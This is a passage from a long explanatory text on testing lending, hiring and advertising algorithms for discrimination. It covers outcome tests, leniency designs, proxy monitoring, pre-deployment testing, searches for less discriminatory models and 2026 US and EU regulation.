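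Comparing group averages can mislead, a problem called *infra-marginality*. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with police searches. Suppose White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance apply the same standard to both groups, yet their searches succeed 75% of the time for White drivers and 50% for Black drivers. Anyone comparing only these averages would wrongly conclude that the officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

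The same thing can happen in lending. In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 applicants differ in their chances of repaying.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 200 |
| 90% | 200 | 400 |
| 82% | 200 | 400 |

The next table shows how the borrowers turn out under two lending rules.

| Minimum chance of repaying | Average repayment, A | Average repayment, B | Marginal repayment, A | Marginal repayment, B |
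|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for everyone | 96.0% | 92.7% | 90% | 90% |
| 82% for A, 90% for B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 82% | 90% |

Under the first rule, the lender treats everyone alike, but the averages make it look harder on group A. Under the second, it refuses 400 people from group B who are as likely to repay as 200 it accepts from group A, yet the averages are almost equal. The marginal rates correctly show equal treatment under the first rule and harsher treatment of group B under the second.

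Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the lender's or officer's real threshold together with the distribution of risk in each group. This *threshold test* needs considerable statistical knowledge, according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), and its results depend on the assumed shape of that distribution.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a rule that finds discrimination against a group only if the group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. The rule avoids the false alarm in the first row, where the lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, because group B's repayment rate is not higher. It misses the double standard in the second row, where group B has a lower approval rate but also a slightly lower repayment rate. An investigator should therefore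 treat a negative result as inconclusive.

A positive result is sound if one group's share of applicants rises (or falls) steadily as the chance of repayment increases. This condition can fail when risk is easier to judge in one group than in the other. In an example by Gaebler and Goel, a lender requires every applicant to have at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group, whose good and bad risks are easier to tell apart. Credit files that are thorough for one group and thin for another could produce this pattern. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data from an online lender, though those data include repayment only for people who got loans.

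### Finding the marginal cases

The study of the British lender identified marginal applicants by comparing strict and lenient loan examiners. Suppose a strict examiner and a lenient one each receive 1,000 randomly assigned applicants from each of two groups.

| | Strict: loans made (repaid) | Lenient: loans made (repaid) | Repaid among the extra loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 (540) | 700 (620) | 80 of 100 |
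| Group B | 500 (460) | 600 (552) | 92 of 100 |

Because applicants were assigned to examiners at random, the lenient examiner's extra 100 loans show how often marginal applicants repay. Across all loans, group B's repayment rate is only about 3 percentage points higher than group A's, but among the marginal applicants it is 12 points higher.

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) sets out what the method requires. Assignment to examiners must be as good as random, and the examiner must affect the outcome only through the decision. An examiner who also coached borrowers on budgeting would break the second condition. Lenient examiners must also tend to accept the people whom strict ones would accept. Li and colleagues checked for this in their hiring data and found that a lenient recruiter raised the chance of an interview about equally across demographic and educational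 groups.

Another problem arises when many examiners each decide only a few cases. If an examiner has decided ten applications, approving one more of them would raise her measured leniency by ten percentage points, so the measure partly reflects the applicant under study. This moves the estimate back towards the misleading comparison that the method was supposed to replace. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend excluding each applicant's own case from the leniency measure used for that applicant.

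In a fully automated system, the cut-off identifies marginal applicants without the need to compare strict and lenient examiners. If a lender accepts scores of 680 and above, an investigator can compare borrowers who scored between 680 and 689. If 95% of borrowers from one group repay and 92% from another, the score understates the first group's prospects. By the formula above, an investigator would need more than 1,000 borrowers per group in that range to detect the gap reliably, and a small lender may not have that many.

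An outcome test depends on choosing the right outcome as much as on finding the right people. At the British lender, a test based on early default would have cleared the firm, because the gap for immigrants appeared only in long-run profit. According to *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, a marginal test can reject the claim that a decision-maker ranks people by an accurate prediction of a mandated outcome. The cause of a rejection may be prejudice, bad prediction or the pursuit of some other outcome. Only the last is a fault in the proxy, so an investigator who finds a gap still has to look at what the system optimises.

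### Watching the proxy and the goal together

A firm can look for such a fault directly in its own system by tracking the measure it optimises alongside a slower one that is closer to the goal. This monitoring extends the earlier second-outcome comparison, which covers people with equal scores at one time, by following both measures over time. In an invented example, a lender trains its model on 12-month default but wants borrowers to repay over 36 months.

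| Loans made in | Default by month 12 | Default by month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| Year 2 | 4.4% | 12.1% |
| Year 3 | 3.9% | 12.0% |

The proxy improves every year, but performance on the actual goal stays the same. Defaults after month 12 have risen from 7.0% to 8.1% of loans, so the model appears to be selecting borrowers who default later rather than borrowers who don't default. A worsening economy could produce the same figures, so the lender also needs to compare these loans with loans it made without the model in the same months.

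A stalled goal is harder to confirm than an improving proxy. Detecting a fall from 5.0% to 3.9% with 80% power takes about 5,500 loans a year. Detecting the same 1.1-point fall from 12.0% takes about 13,000, because rates near 12% vary more by chance than rates near 5%. A lender that makes 6,000 loans a year could therefore see the proxy improve but be unable to tell whether the goal had stalled or improved by as much. It also has to wait three years for each row of the table, although checks at months 18 and 24 would give some warning. An advertiser can compare credited sales with total sales within weeks.

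Inputs can give an earlier signal that applicants are adapting. Credit modellers often use the *population stability index*, which compares the share of applicants in each band of an input at training, $e_i$, with the current share, $a_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Lenders commonly take a population stability index below 0.1 to mean that the mix of applicants has changed little. In the earlier example of a lender that required £1,000 in the bank, suppose the share of applicants with £1,000 to £1,100 doubles from 10% to 20% and the other bands shrink in proportion. The index is only 0.08, so this check would miss the change even though applicants were probably topping up their accounts.

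Checking the scores near the cut-off is a more sensitive test. If 400 applications score within five points of it, about 200 should fall on each side, and chance would seldom move either count by more than 20. If 260 fall above it, someone is probably adjusting the entries, as loan officers did in the study by Berg and colleagues.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They recommend stating a model's purpose, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it as customers and markets change. They apply the same principles to models from vendors, even when a vendor withholds the code.

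A bank could follow this advice and still miss a bad proxy. If it has defined the model's objective as predicting 12-month default, a model that predicts default accurately will pass. The guidance also defines model risk by its financial consequences, so a bank could leave borrowers' hardship out of its checks. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, excludes generative AI, and sets no enforceable standards. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the same revision withdrew 1997 examination guidance specific to credit scoring models.

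Firms rarely publish cases in which their own monitoring caught a proxy diverging from the goal, since such reports would help competitors and plaintiffs. The best evidence from lending comes from outside researchers who studied a firm's old records, as at the British lender, and found the divergence long after the firm had made the loans.

### Who gets to look

| Method | Who can use it | What it misses |
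|---|---|---|
| Matched applications | Researchers, regulators, campaign groups | Stand-ins the tester didn't vary, and the quality of the people hired |
| Outcome test at the margin | The firm, or anyone who obtains its records | Wrongly refused people far below the cut-off, and harm outside the chosen outcome |
| Monitoring proxy against goal | The firm, or a regulator that can demand the data | Harm that nobody decided to measure |

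Litigants can sometimes obtain records that researchers never see, but those records may lack the information litigants need. Workday, for example, says the data in its case does not include applicants' ages.

Researchers who study platforms have lost some of their tools. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter (now X) ended free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Researchers can still run paired-ad audits because anyone can buy an advertisement, but they see only what the platform reports to its advertisers.

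In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from platforms with more than 45 million users there. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain that the first route has applied since 2023 and covers data anyone can already see on the platform. Researchers apply to the platform for this data. The second route, which came fully into effect in October 2025, covers internal data, and researchers apply through national regulators. In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, lists negative effects on non-discrimination among these risks, so a study of skewed job advertisements could qualify.

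Regulators and courts have repeatedly had to enforce the first route. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of their requests. The access X offered was equivalent to a service anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to open its public data to Democracy Reporting International, which was studying risks ahead of Hungary's elections. The ruling confirmed that researchers have a right to such data and can sue in the country where they are based.

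In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies. X must make data access free and state in its terms of service that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, warns that too few details have been published to show how X will now vet applicants, and that researchers will find out only by applying.

The main dispute about ad delivery is whether a platform's predictions about men and women are accurate or a stereotype. Researchers can't settle this with public data. They would need the platform's internal data on estimated action rates for a job advertisement and the clicks that followed, ideally from users who were shown it at random. Researchers can request such data under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, and many requests will go to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the largest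 platforms have their EU base in Ireland. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide to the procedure by the law firm Matheson, reported in 2026 that the regulator had not yet used its power to make a platform hand over such data. A platform that receives a request can ask for amendments, and the process may then go to mediation. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in a pilot programme for the scheme, also describes significant practical barriers.

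The Act also requires the platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents lengthy and often hard to understand. They have helped build a searchable library of the documents, which researchers can use to check whether a platform has named discrimination in job advertising as a risk before asking for the data behind it. Article 40 does not cover a bank's loan book or an employer's applicant files, so researchers still need the firm's consent to see them.

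## Testing before deployment

Most of the faults described so far were discovered only after a system had been making decisions for months or years. Companies could look for many of them before deployment with seven tests, ordered here from the fastest and least expensive to the slowest and most expensive. The first requires only a document, but the last puts real loans and jobs at risk, so it makes sense to run it only on a system that has passed the others.

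### Before anyone trains a model

The developer first writes down whose goal the system serves, which outcome variable represents that goal, and how the two differ. A lender might record that its owners want a return over the life of each loan, that its customers want loans they can afford, and that the model predicts only whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within 12 months. The known gaps would include later defaults, hardship among people who repay, and everyone the lender refuses. Before anyone sees a result, the lender should also record in this statement the measures it will use to judge the model.

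For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Firms nearly always decided case by case how much predictive performance to give up for a smaller disparity. Some teams measured performance by how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones, others by the share of correct predictions, and others by dollars lost.

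A team that chooses its measure after testing can pick the one that favours the model it already likes. Writing down the goal and its proxy beforehand makes this harder, but the statement will omit any gap between them that nobody thought of, and a company can define its goal so narrowly that the proxy fits it automatically. Staff who handle complaints may know more than the developers about what the proxy leaves out.

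The second test compares the outcome variable with a slower record that is closer to the goal. The same method exposed the health-care tool's reliance on costs. A bank lawyer described a weaker check to Black and colleagues. The bank compares the default rates that a model predicts for each group with the group's historical rates, and treats the model as low-risk if it doesn't widen the gap between groups. This shows only that the model reproduces the recorded outcome. The health-care tool could have passed a similar check, because its predicted costs would have matched past costs for both Black and White patients.

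### Backtests on later loans and a different policy

Developers usually test a model on randomly held-out records from the same years as the training data. In a harder backtest, they train the model on loans from, say, 2019 to 2021 and test it on loans from 2022. Rajan and colleagues fitted a subprime default model to early loans, and it failed this kind of test badly.

Later records still cover only people whom the lender accepted. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) describes credit datasets as snapshots taken under a single, fixed acceptance rule. A lender can partly imitate a new rule by hiding some of its own records from the model. Suppose it has always accepted applicants who score 600 or above. It can train a model only on borrowers who scored at least 650, then compare the model's predictions for those between 600 and 649 with their known outcomes. If the model predicts that 8% of them defaulted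 and 12% actually did, it will probably be too optimistic about people below 600 as well. The lender can't tell by how much, since it has no outcomes for them.

Economic conditions can change too. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, tested credit models under two such changes. In one, the lender raised its approval threshold, as lenders do when credit tightens. In the other, the researchers removed a tenth of the borrowers who had repaid, to imitate a market where more people default.

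### Changing only what should not matter

In an input-change test, the developer alters one irrelevant detail of an application and scores both versions. The detail might be the applicant's name, the typeface, the background of a video, or whether a language model polished the summary. A developer can get thousands of results in an afternoon, while an outside tester has to send applications to employers and wait for replies. The test should use the employer's actual prompt and cut-off, because Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in seemingly fair models after adding realistic details to the prompt.

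Suppose a developer swaps the names on 1,000 applications. Forty candidates pass only with a White name, and 20 pass only with a Black name. The gap in pass rates is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points ($\sqrt{60}/1000$), so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the split had been 30 and 30, the gap would have been zero, but the name would still have decided the result for 60 people. The developer should therefore report the number of changed decisions as well as the gap. Some language models give different answers to identical inputs, so the developer should also score a sample of unchanged applications twice to see how many decisions change anyway.

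A tool that ignored the whole application would pass this test. To rule that out, the developer can also delete something that should matter, such as a licence the job requires, and check that the score falls.

The method works poorly for inputs that are partly relevant. Changing an applicant's college changes information about both race and education, so a different score doesn't show which of the two the model used. Lenders use judgement for such inputs. A regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often sort inputs into a red list that models may not use, a yellow list that needs further analysis, and a green list with a clear connection to credit. But they sort inputs one at a time, so they can miss inputs that are strong stand-ins for race only in combination.

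### Simulating feedback and adaptation

Old records can't show how people would respond to a rule that nobody has used. *Simulating Eutopia* argues that measuring long-term harm directly would mean deploying rules the developer expects to fail, which is ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulation. The developer can instead build a simulation that specifies how applicants' finances and behaviour respond to decisions, then run each candidate policy in it for many rounds.

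D'Amour and co-authors (2020) simulated lending in *Fairness Is Not Static*, which Srinivasan (2020) summarises in *ML-fairness-gym*. They extended Liu and colleagues' model of how loans change borrowers' credit scores by letting the new scores affect later decisions. One simulated bank maximised profit. Another did the same but had to approve equal shares of creditworthy applicants from two groups at every step. Those shares were still unequal when measured over the whole simulation.

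| Creditworthy applicants approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Both years | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) |

The bank treated the groups equally each year, but most of group B's creditworthy applicants applied in the year the bank was strict. An auditor who checked only the yearly figures would find nothing wrong.

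In *Simulating Eutopia*, past decisions also affect how many people apply. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Each year, a quarter of the people refused give up and are not replaced, and everyone else applies again. After five years, group A has about 590 applicants and group B about 444. The impact ratio is still 0.67, but group B now gets only half as many loans as group A, down from two-thirds.

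The result depends entirely on the assumption that a quarter of refused applicants give up. *FairSense* (2025) takes its assumptions about lending from existing studies and uses simulation as a "what-if" analysis to estimate how different settings affect fairness over time. A policy that does harm under every plausible setting is probably a bad one, but simulation can't rule out harm from responses that the modelers didn't include.

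Simulations can also test whether a proposed remedy works when the lender sees repayment only for people it accepts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* simulated a lending market and found that existing fairness-aware methods behaved much like an ordinary learning algorithm and could not correct unfairness across the whole population.

### A silent run beside the old process

In a silent run, the new model scores every real application while the old process still makes the decisions. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 applications.

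| | New model would accept | New model would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Old process accepts | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Old process refuses | 1,200 | 2,800 |

The lender can immediately examine the applicants on whom the two processes disagree, and may find that the new model misreads a form or receives blank fields that the training data never contained. Later, the lender can compare repayment rates. If 97% of the 1,000 people whom only the old process accepted repay, compared with 95% of the 5,000 whom both accepted, the new model would have refused some of the safest customers.

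The silent run provides no repayment data for the 1,200 people whom only the new model would accept. It also can't reveal gaming, since nobody has a reason to adapt to a score that doesn't affect decisions. Similarly, an advertising platform can log which users a new model would have chosen, but not whether they would have clicked on an advertisement they never saw. If loan officers or recruiters can see the scores, they may start to follow them, which spoils the comparison.

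### A staged launch with a holdout

To learn about people whom a model refuses, the lender has to accept some of them. Suppose it refuses 10,000 applicants and approves 1% of them at random, which gives 100 loans. If 20 of the borrowers default, the estimated default rate is 20%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. The true rate for all 10,000 probably lies between about 12% and 28%. A lender that accepts only risks under 10% can conclude that its refusals were right on average, but some groups among them may be much safer. If 25 of the loans went to people without a credit file, and 20% of those defaulted, the standard error for that group would be 8 points. Halving the error for the whole pool to 2 points would take 400 loans.

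If the lender earns £100 on a repaid loan and loses £600 on a default, the 100 loans cost it £4,000, or 40p for each refused applicant. It can reduce the cost by choosing more of the holdout from people just below the cut-off. Suppose half the refused applicants are close to the cut-off and default at a rate of 12%, while the other half default at 28%. Splitting the 100 loans evenly leads to 20 expected defaults. Making 80 loans to the group near the cut-off and 20 to the riskier group reduces that to about 15, and cuts the standard error of the default rate near the cut-off from 4.6 percentage points to 3.6. But to estimate the rate for all 10,000 refused applicants, the lender then has to give each of the 20 riskier loans four times the weight of the others, which raises the standard error of that estimate from about 4 points to 5.3. The uneven split is therefore useful to a lender considering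 a slightly lower cut-off, but an even split is better for estimating the default rate among everyone it turns away.

The ethical problem is the harm to borrowers who default, since they may owe fees and find it harder to get credit later. The objection in *Simulating Eutopia* to deploying rules that one expects to fail applies here too, though to 100 people instead of everyone. In the lender's favour, these borrowers asked for the loans and would otherwise have been refused. Borrowers in the Nigerian trial of random approvals felt better off, although their loans were small. The lender can limit the harm by capping loan sizes, waiving late fees and leaving out applicants who are very likely to default, though the results then won't cover those applicants. It should also state on the application form that it approves some applications at random, because applicants can't object to a trial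 they don't know about.

The reverse holdout, which refuses qualified applicants at random, is much harder to justify. An employer could interview a random 1% of the people its hiring tool rejects, though this would take recruiters' time. Recruiters should not know which candidates the tool rejected, and must be free to hire them, or the interviews would waste the candidates' time. An advertiser can withhold a campaign from a random control group, losing only the sales it would have made there. An ordinary comparison of two advertisements is inadequate because divergent delivery gives them different audiences.

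A staged launch starts with a small share of decisions, perhaps 5%, and expands only if certain harms stay below limits set in advance. These should include harms that the objective leaves out, such as requests for hardship arrangements or repeated late fees. Suppose 4% of a lender's customers normally ask for hardship arrangements, and the first stage has 500 borrowers. The lender expects 20 requests and decides to stop at 30. If the new model changes nothing, the lender has about a 2% chance of stopping needlessly. If the true rate has doubled to 8%, the lender will stop about 96% of the time, but if it has risen to 6%, the lender will miss the increase almost half the time. Each stage also has to last as long as the harm takes to appear, which for a three-year loan may be longer than the lender is willing to wait.

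### Many models with the same accuracy

A model that passes these tests may still treat one group worse than it needs to. In an invented example, two groups of 500 people apply for loans, and 400 in each group would repay. Two models each wrongly approve 30 people in each group and wrongly refuse 80 across the two groups.

| | Good applicants refused in A | Good applicants refused in B | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B |
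|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 60 | 82% | 74% |
| Model 2 | 40 | 40 | 78% | 78% |

The lender makes the same number of loans and has the same number of defaults with either model. An objective that counts only errors scores them equally, so the disparity in Model 1 is a side effect. Chance can decide which model the lender gets, because training usually involves random choices, such as which records the algorithm uses and in what order. Researchers use the term *model multiplicity* when models perform equally well but differ in other ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call it *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

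Testing before deployment is important because of US law on disparate impact. A rejected applicant first has to show a disparity, and the lender can then defend its rule as necessary for its business. The applicant can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the lender equally well with a smaller disparity. When the rule is a model, researchers call this alternative a *less discriminatory algorithm*.

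Gillis and colleagues search for one systematically. Let $\Delta(f)$ be the largest gap between groups in the share of good applicants that model $f$ refuses. The search minimises $\Delta(f)$ on condition that

$$\text{FNR}(f) \le \text{FNR}_0, \qquad \text{FPR}(f) \le \text{FPR}_0$$

Here FNR is the share of good applicants that the model refuses, FPR is the share of bad applicants that it approves, and the subscript 0 marks the lender's existing model. Separate limits on the two rates protect the lender better than a single limit on accuracy, since a default usually costs more than a missed customer. The method covers every model that compares a weighted sum of inputs with a cut-off. If it finds no improvement, it can prove that no model of this type would do better on those data.

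The researchers ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two kinds of existing model and three sets of market conditions. They found a less discriminatory model in all 18, and in 15 the alternative still had a smaller gap than the existing model on new test data. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a common kind of model, under ordinary conditions. Each cell lists the existing model first and the alternative second.

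| Dataset | Gap, search data | Gap, test data | Good applicants refused, test data | Bad applicants approved, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit lines | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Income prediction | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The FICO result is the most impressive, but its groups are defined by how much information people have in their credit files, which is not a protected trait. Both error rates also rose by about one percentage point on the test data, so the alternative was slightly worse for the lender. When the researchers removed a tenth of the good borrowers, the search narrowed the gap only from 13.9% to 9.5% on the search data. The German alternative approved 62% of bad applicants on the test data, up from 34%, so lenders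 would not consider it equally good. The researchers had searched for it using about 200 people and 56 inputs, so it probably fitted patterns specific to that sample.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) give an extreme example of this problem in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*. A rule that selects only those who repaid in the old data and every applicant in the new data has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but is useless. They therefore argue that a court should ask whether a proposed model can reasonably be expected to do as well as the original on future applicants, with significantly less disparity.

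Accuracy and equality can conflict in theory, but the conflict seldom matters. Suppose two groups of 500 people have repayment rates of 90% and 80%. A perfect model would approve 450 people from the first group and 400 from the second. If a lender's performance is the share of good applicants approved minus the share of bad ones approved, the best way to equalise the numbers is to refuse 50 good applicants from the first group. The lender then approves 800 of the 850 good applicants and no bad ones, for a score of 0.94. Any model that scores less could in principle be replaced by one with no disparity and equal or better performance. The existing model for the FICO data scores about 0.4. However, this argument doesn't show that anyone can find the better model without knowing in advance who will repay.

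Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard in general, though Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with full information could efficiently find one that comes very close. They also tried a simple search that any lender could run, which trains 100 similar models and picks the one with the smallest disparity on a separate set of data. On census data about income, this reduced the gap in selection rates by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Prediction improved slightly for the random-forest models and worsened for a logistic regression. On German credit data, the search did not significantly reduce the gap. The model it picked was the best on new data between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be wary of punishing a firm for rejecting a model that later proved less discriminatory.

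*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a firm should stop searching when the expected benefit of one more model is less than the cost of training it. If training costs £100 and the firm values a one-point reduction in disparity at £20,000, it should stop when it expects the next model to reduce disparity by less than 0.005 points. The firm can't know this expected gain, so the method calculates an upper limit from the models already trained. On credit and housing data, gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. A firm could show a court this calculation, but it also chooses how much it values reducing disparity, and a low enough value would let it stop almost immediately.

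### How lenders search in practice

Most people who described searches for fairer models to Black and colleagues said their firms remove one input at a time and retrain the model. This method is weak when the remaining inputs carry the same information as the one removed. A few firms compare thousands of models and pick the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

Many lenders accept almost no loss of performance to make a model fairer. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in a standard measure was meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it, but won't accept such a loss to reduce a disparity. Business managers usually make the final decision and can reject the fairer model.

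Regulators have not settled how much performance a firm must sacrifice to use a less discriminatory algorithm. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), the US housing department explicitly rejected a requirement that alternatives be "equally effective", while guidance on credit has varied between "equally" and "approximately equally" effective. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, suggested that Honda's and Toyota's car lenders use alternatives that would have cost them interest revenue.

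Many lenders also keep data on race and sex away from the people who build their models, because they fear that using the data would itself count as discrimination. An engineer told Black and colleagues that when a model failed a disparity test, its developers learned only that they had to change it, not what was wrong. Another bank lets developers run an automatic bias check but limits the number of runs to keep them from working out the demographic data from repeated results.

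All these searches keep the outcome variable fixed, so they can't correct a bad proxy.

### Matching tests to faults

The table applies the tests to earlier cases. Its last column is the author's inference, except for eBay, which did run a holdout.

| Test | Case | Fault it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | Advertising that pays for credited sales | The measure includes sales that would have happened anyway |
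| Check of the outcome variable | British high-cost lender | Early default understates the long-run profit from immigrants and older people |
| Backtest on later data | US subprime mortgages | Credit scores no longer mean what they did |
| Input-change test | Bavarian test of video interviews | Glasses and bookshelves change personality scores |
| Simulation of adaptation | Loan officers who could re-enter data | Repeated attempts weaken the cut-off |
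| Silent run | Amazon's recruiting tool | The tool recommends unqualified people |
| Holdout | eBay's search advertising | Sales barely fall without the advertisements |
| Stop limits on outside harms | Meta's scam advertisements | People who click on one scam see more of them |
| Search for a less discriminatory model | Earnest's use of college default rates | A model without that input might predict as well |

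Testing alone would not have prevented several of these faults. Meta's staff knew about the scam advertisements, and a stop limit works only if managers obey it.

### Who has to test, as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest testing duties, but they don't apply yet. It classes systems as high-risk if they are intended to assess people's creditworthiness, filter job applications, evaluate candidates or place targeted job advertisements. Providers will have to test these systems before release against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and examine the training data for bias. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for these uses until 2 December 2027. The tests must suit the system's intended purpose. Because the provider defines that purpose, a narrow definition could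 let a poor proxy pass, although the provider must also assess risks to fundamental rights.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule on 22 April 2026 that removes disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the National Law Review, the Bureau reasons that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and that these words don't refer to effects. It says earlier interpretations relied on legislative history instead of the text. It also argues that liability for effects could push lenders to balance race and other traits in ways that conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The rule still prohibits lenders from intentionally using neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected trait.

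The rule changes the regulator's position but does not settle what the Act prohibits. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act still covers it too, so mortgage lenders remain exposed to such claims. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, has challenged the new rule in court. Ballard Spahr, a law firm, reported in August 2026 that the group had also challenged how the Bureau made the rule, and that the case was proceeding on a lengthy schedule. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims the same month.

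Some states are filling part of the gap. Ballard Spahr reports that Illinois has enacted a disparate-impact standard for credit decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has also barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California employment rules in force since October 2025 make a company's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in discrimination cases. Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2025 to require impact assessments for some automated decisions, with exemptions for job applicants' data and much of the data banks hold. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 requiring yearly impact assessments in lending and hiring, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools.

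US bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk also calls for testing, but it is not enforceable. The loss of federal supervision may matter more than the change in liability. Black and colleagues' interviewees said that lenders tested for discrimination much more because of regulators' regular examinations than because they feared lawsuits. If examiners no longer ask for these tests, some lenders may stop testing even though a court could still hold them liable.
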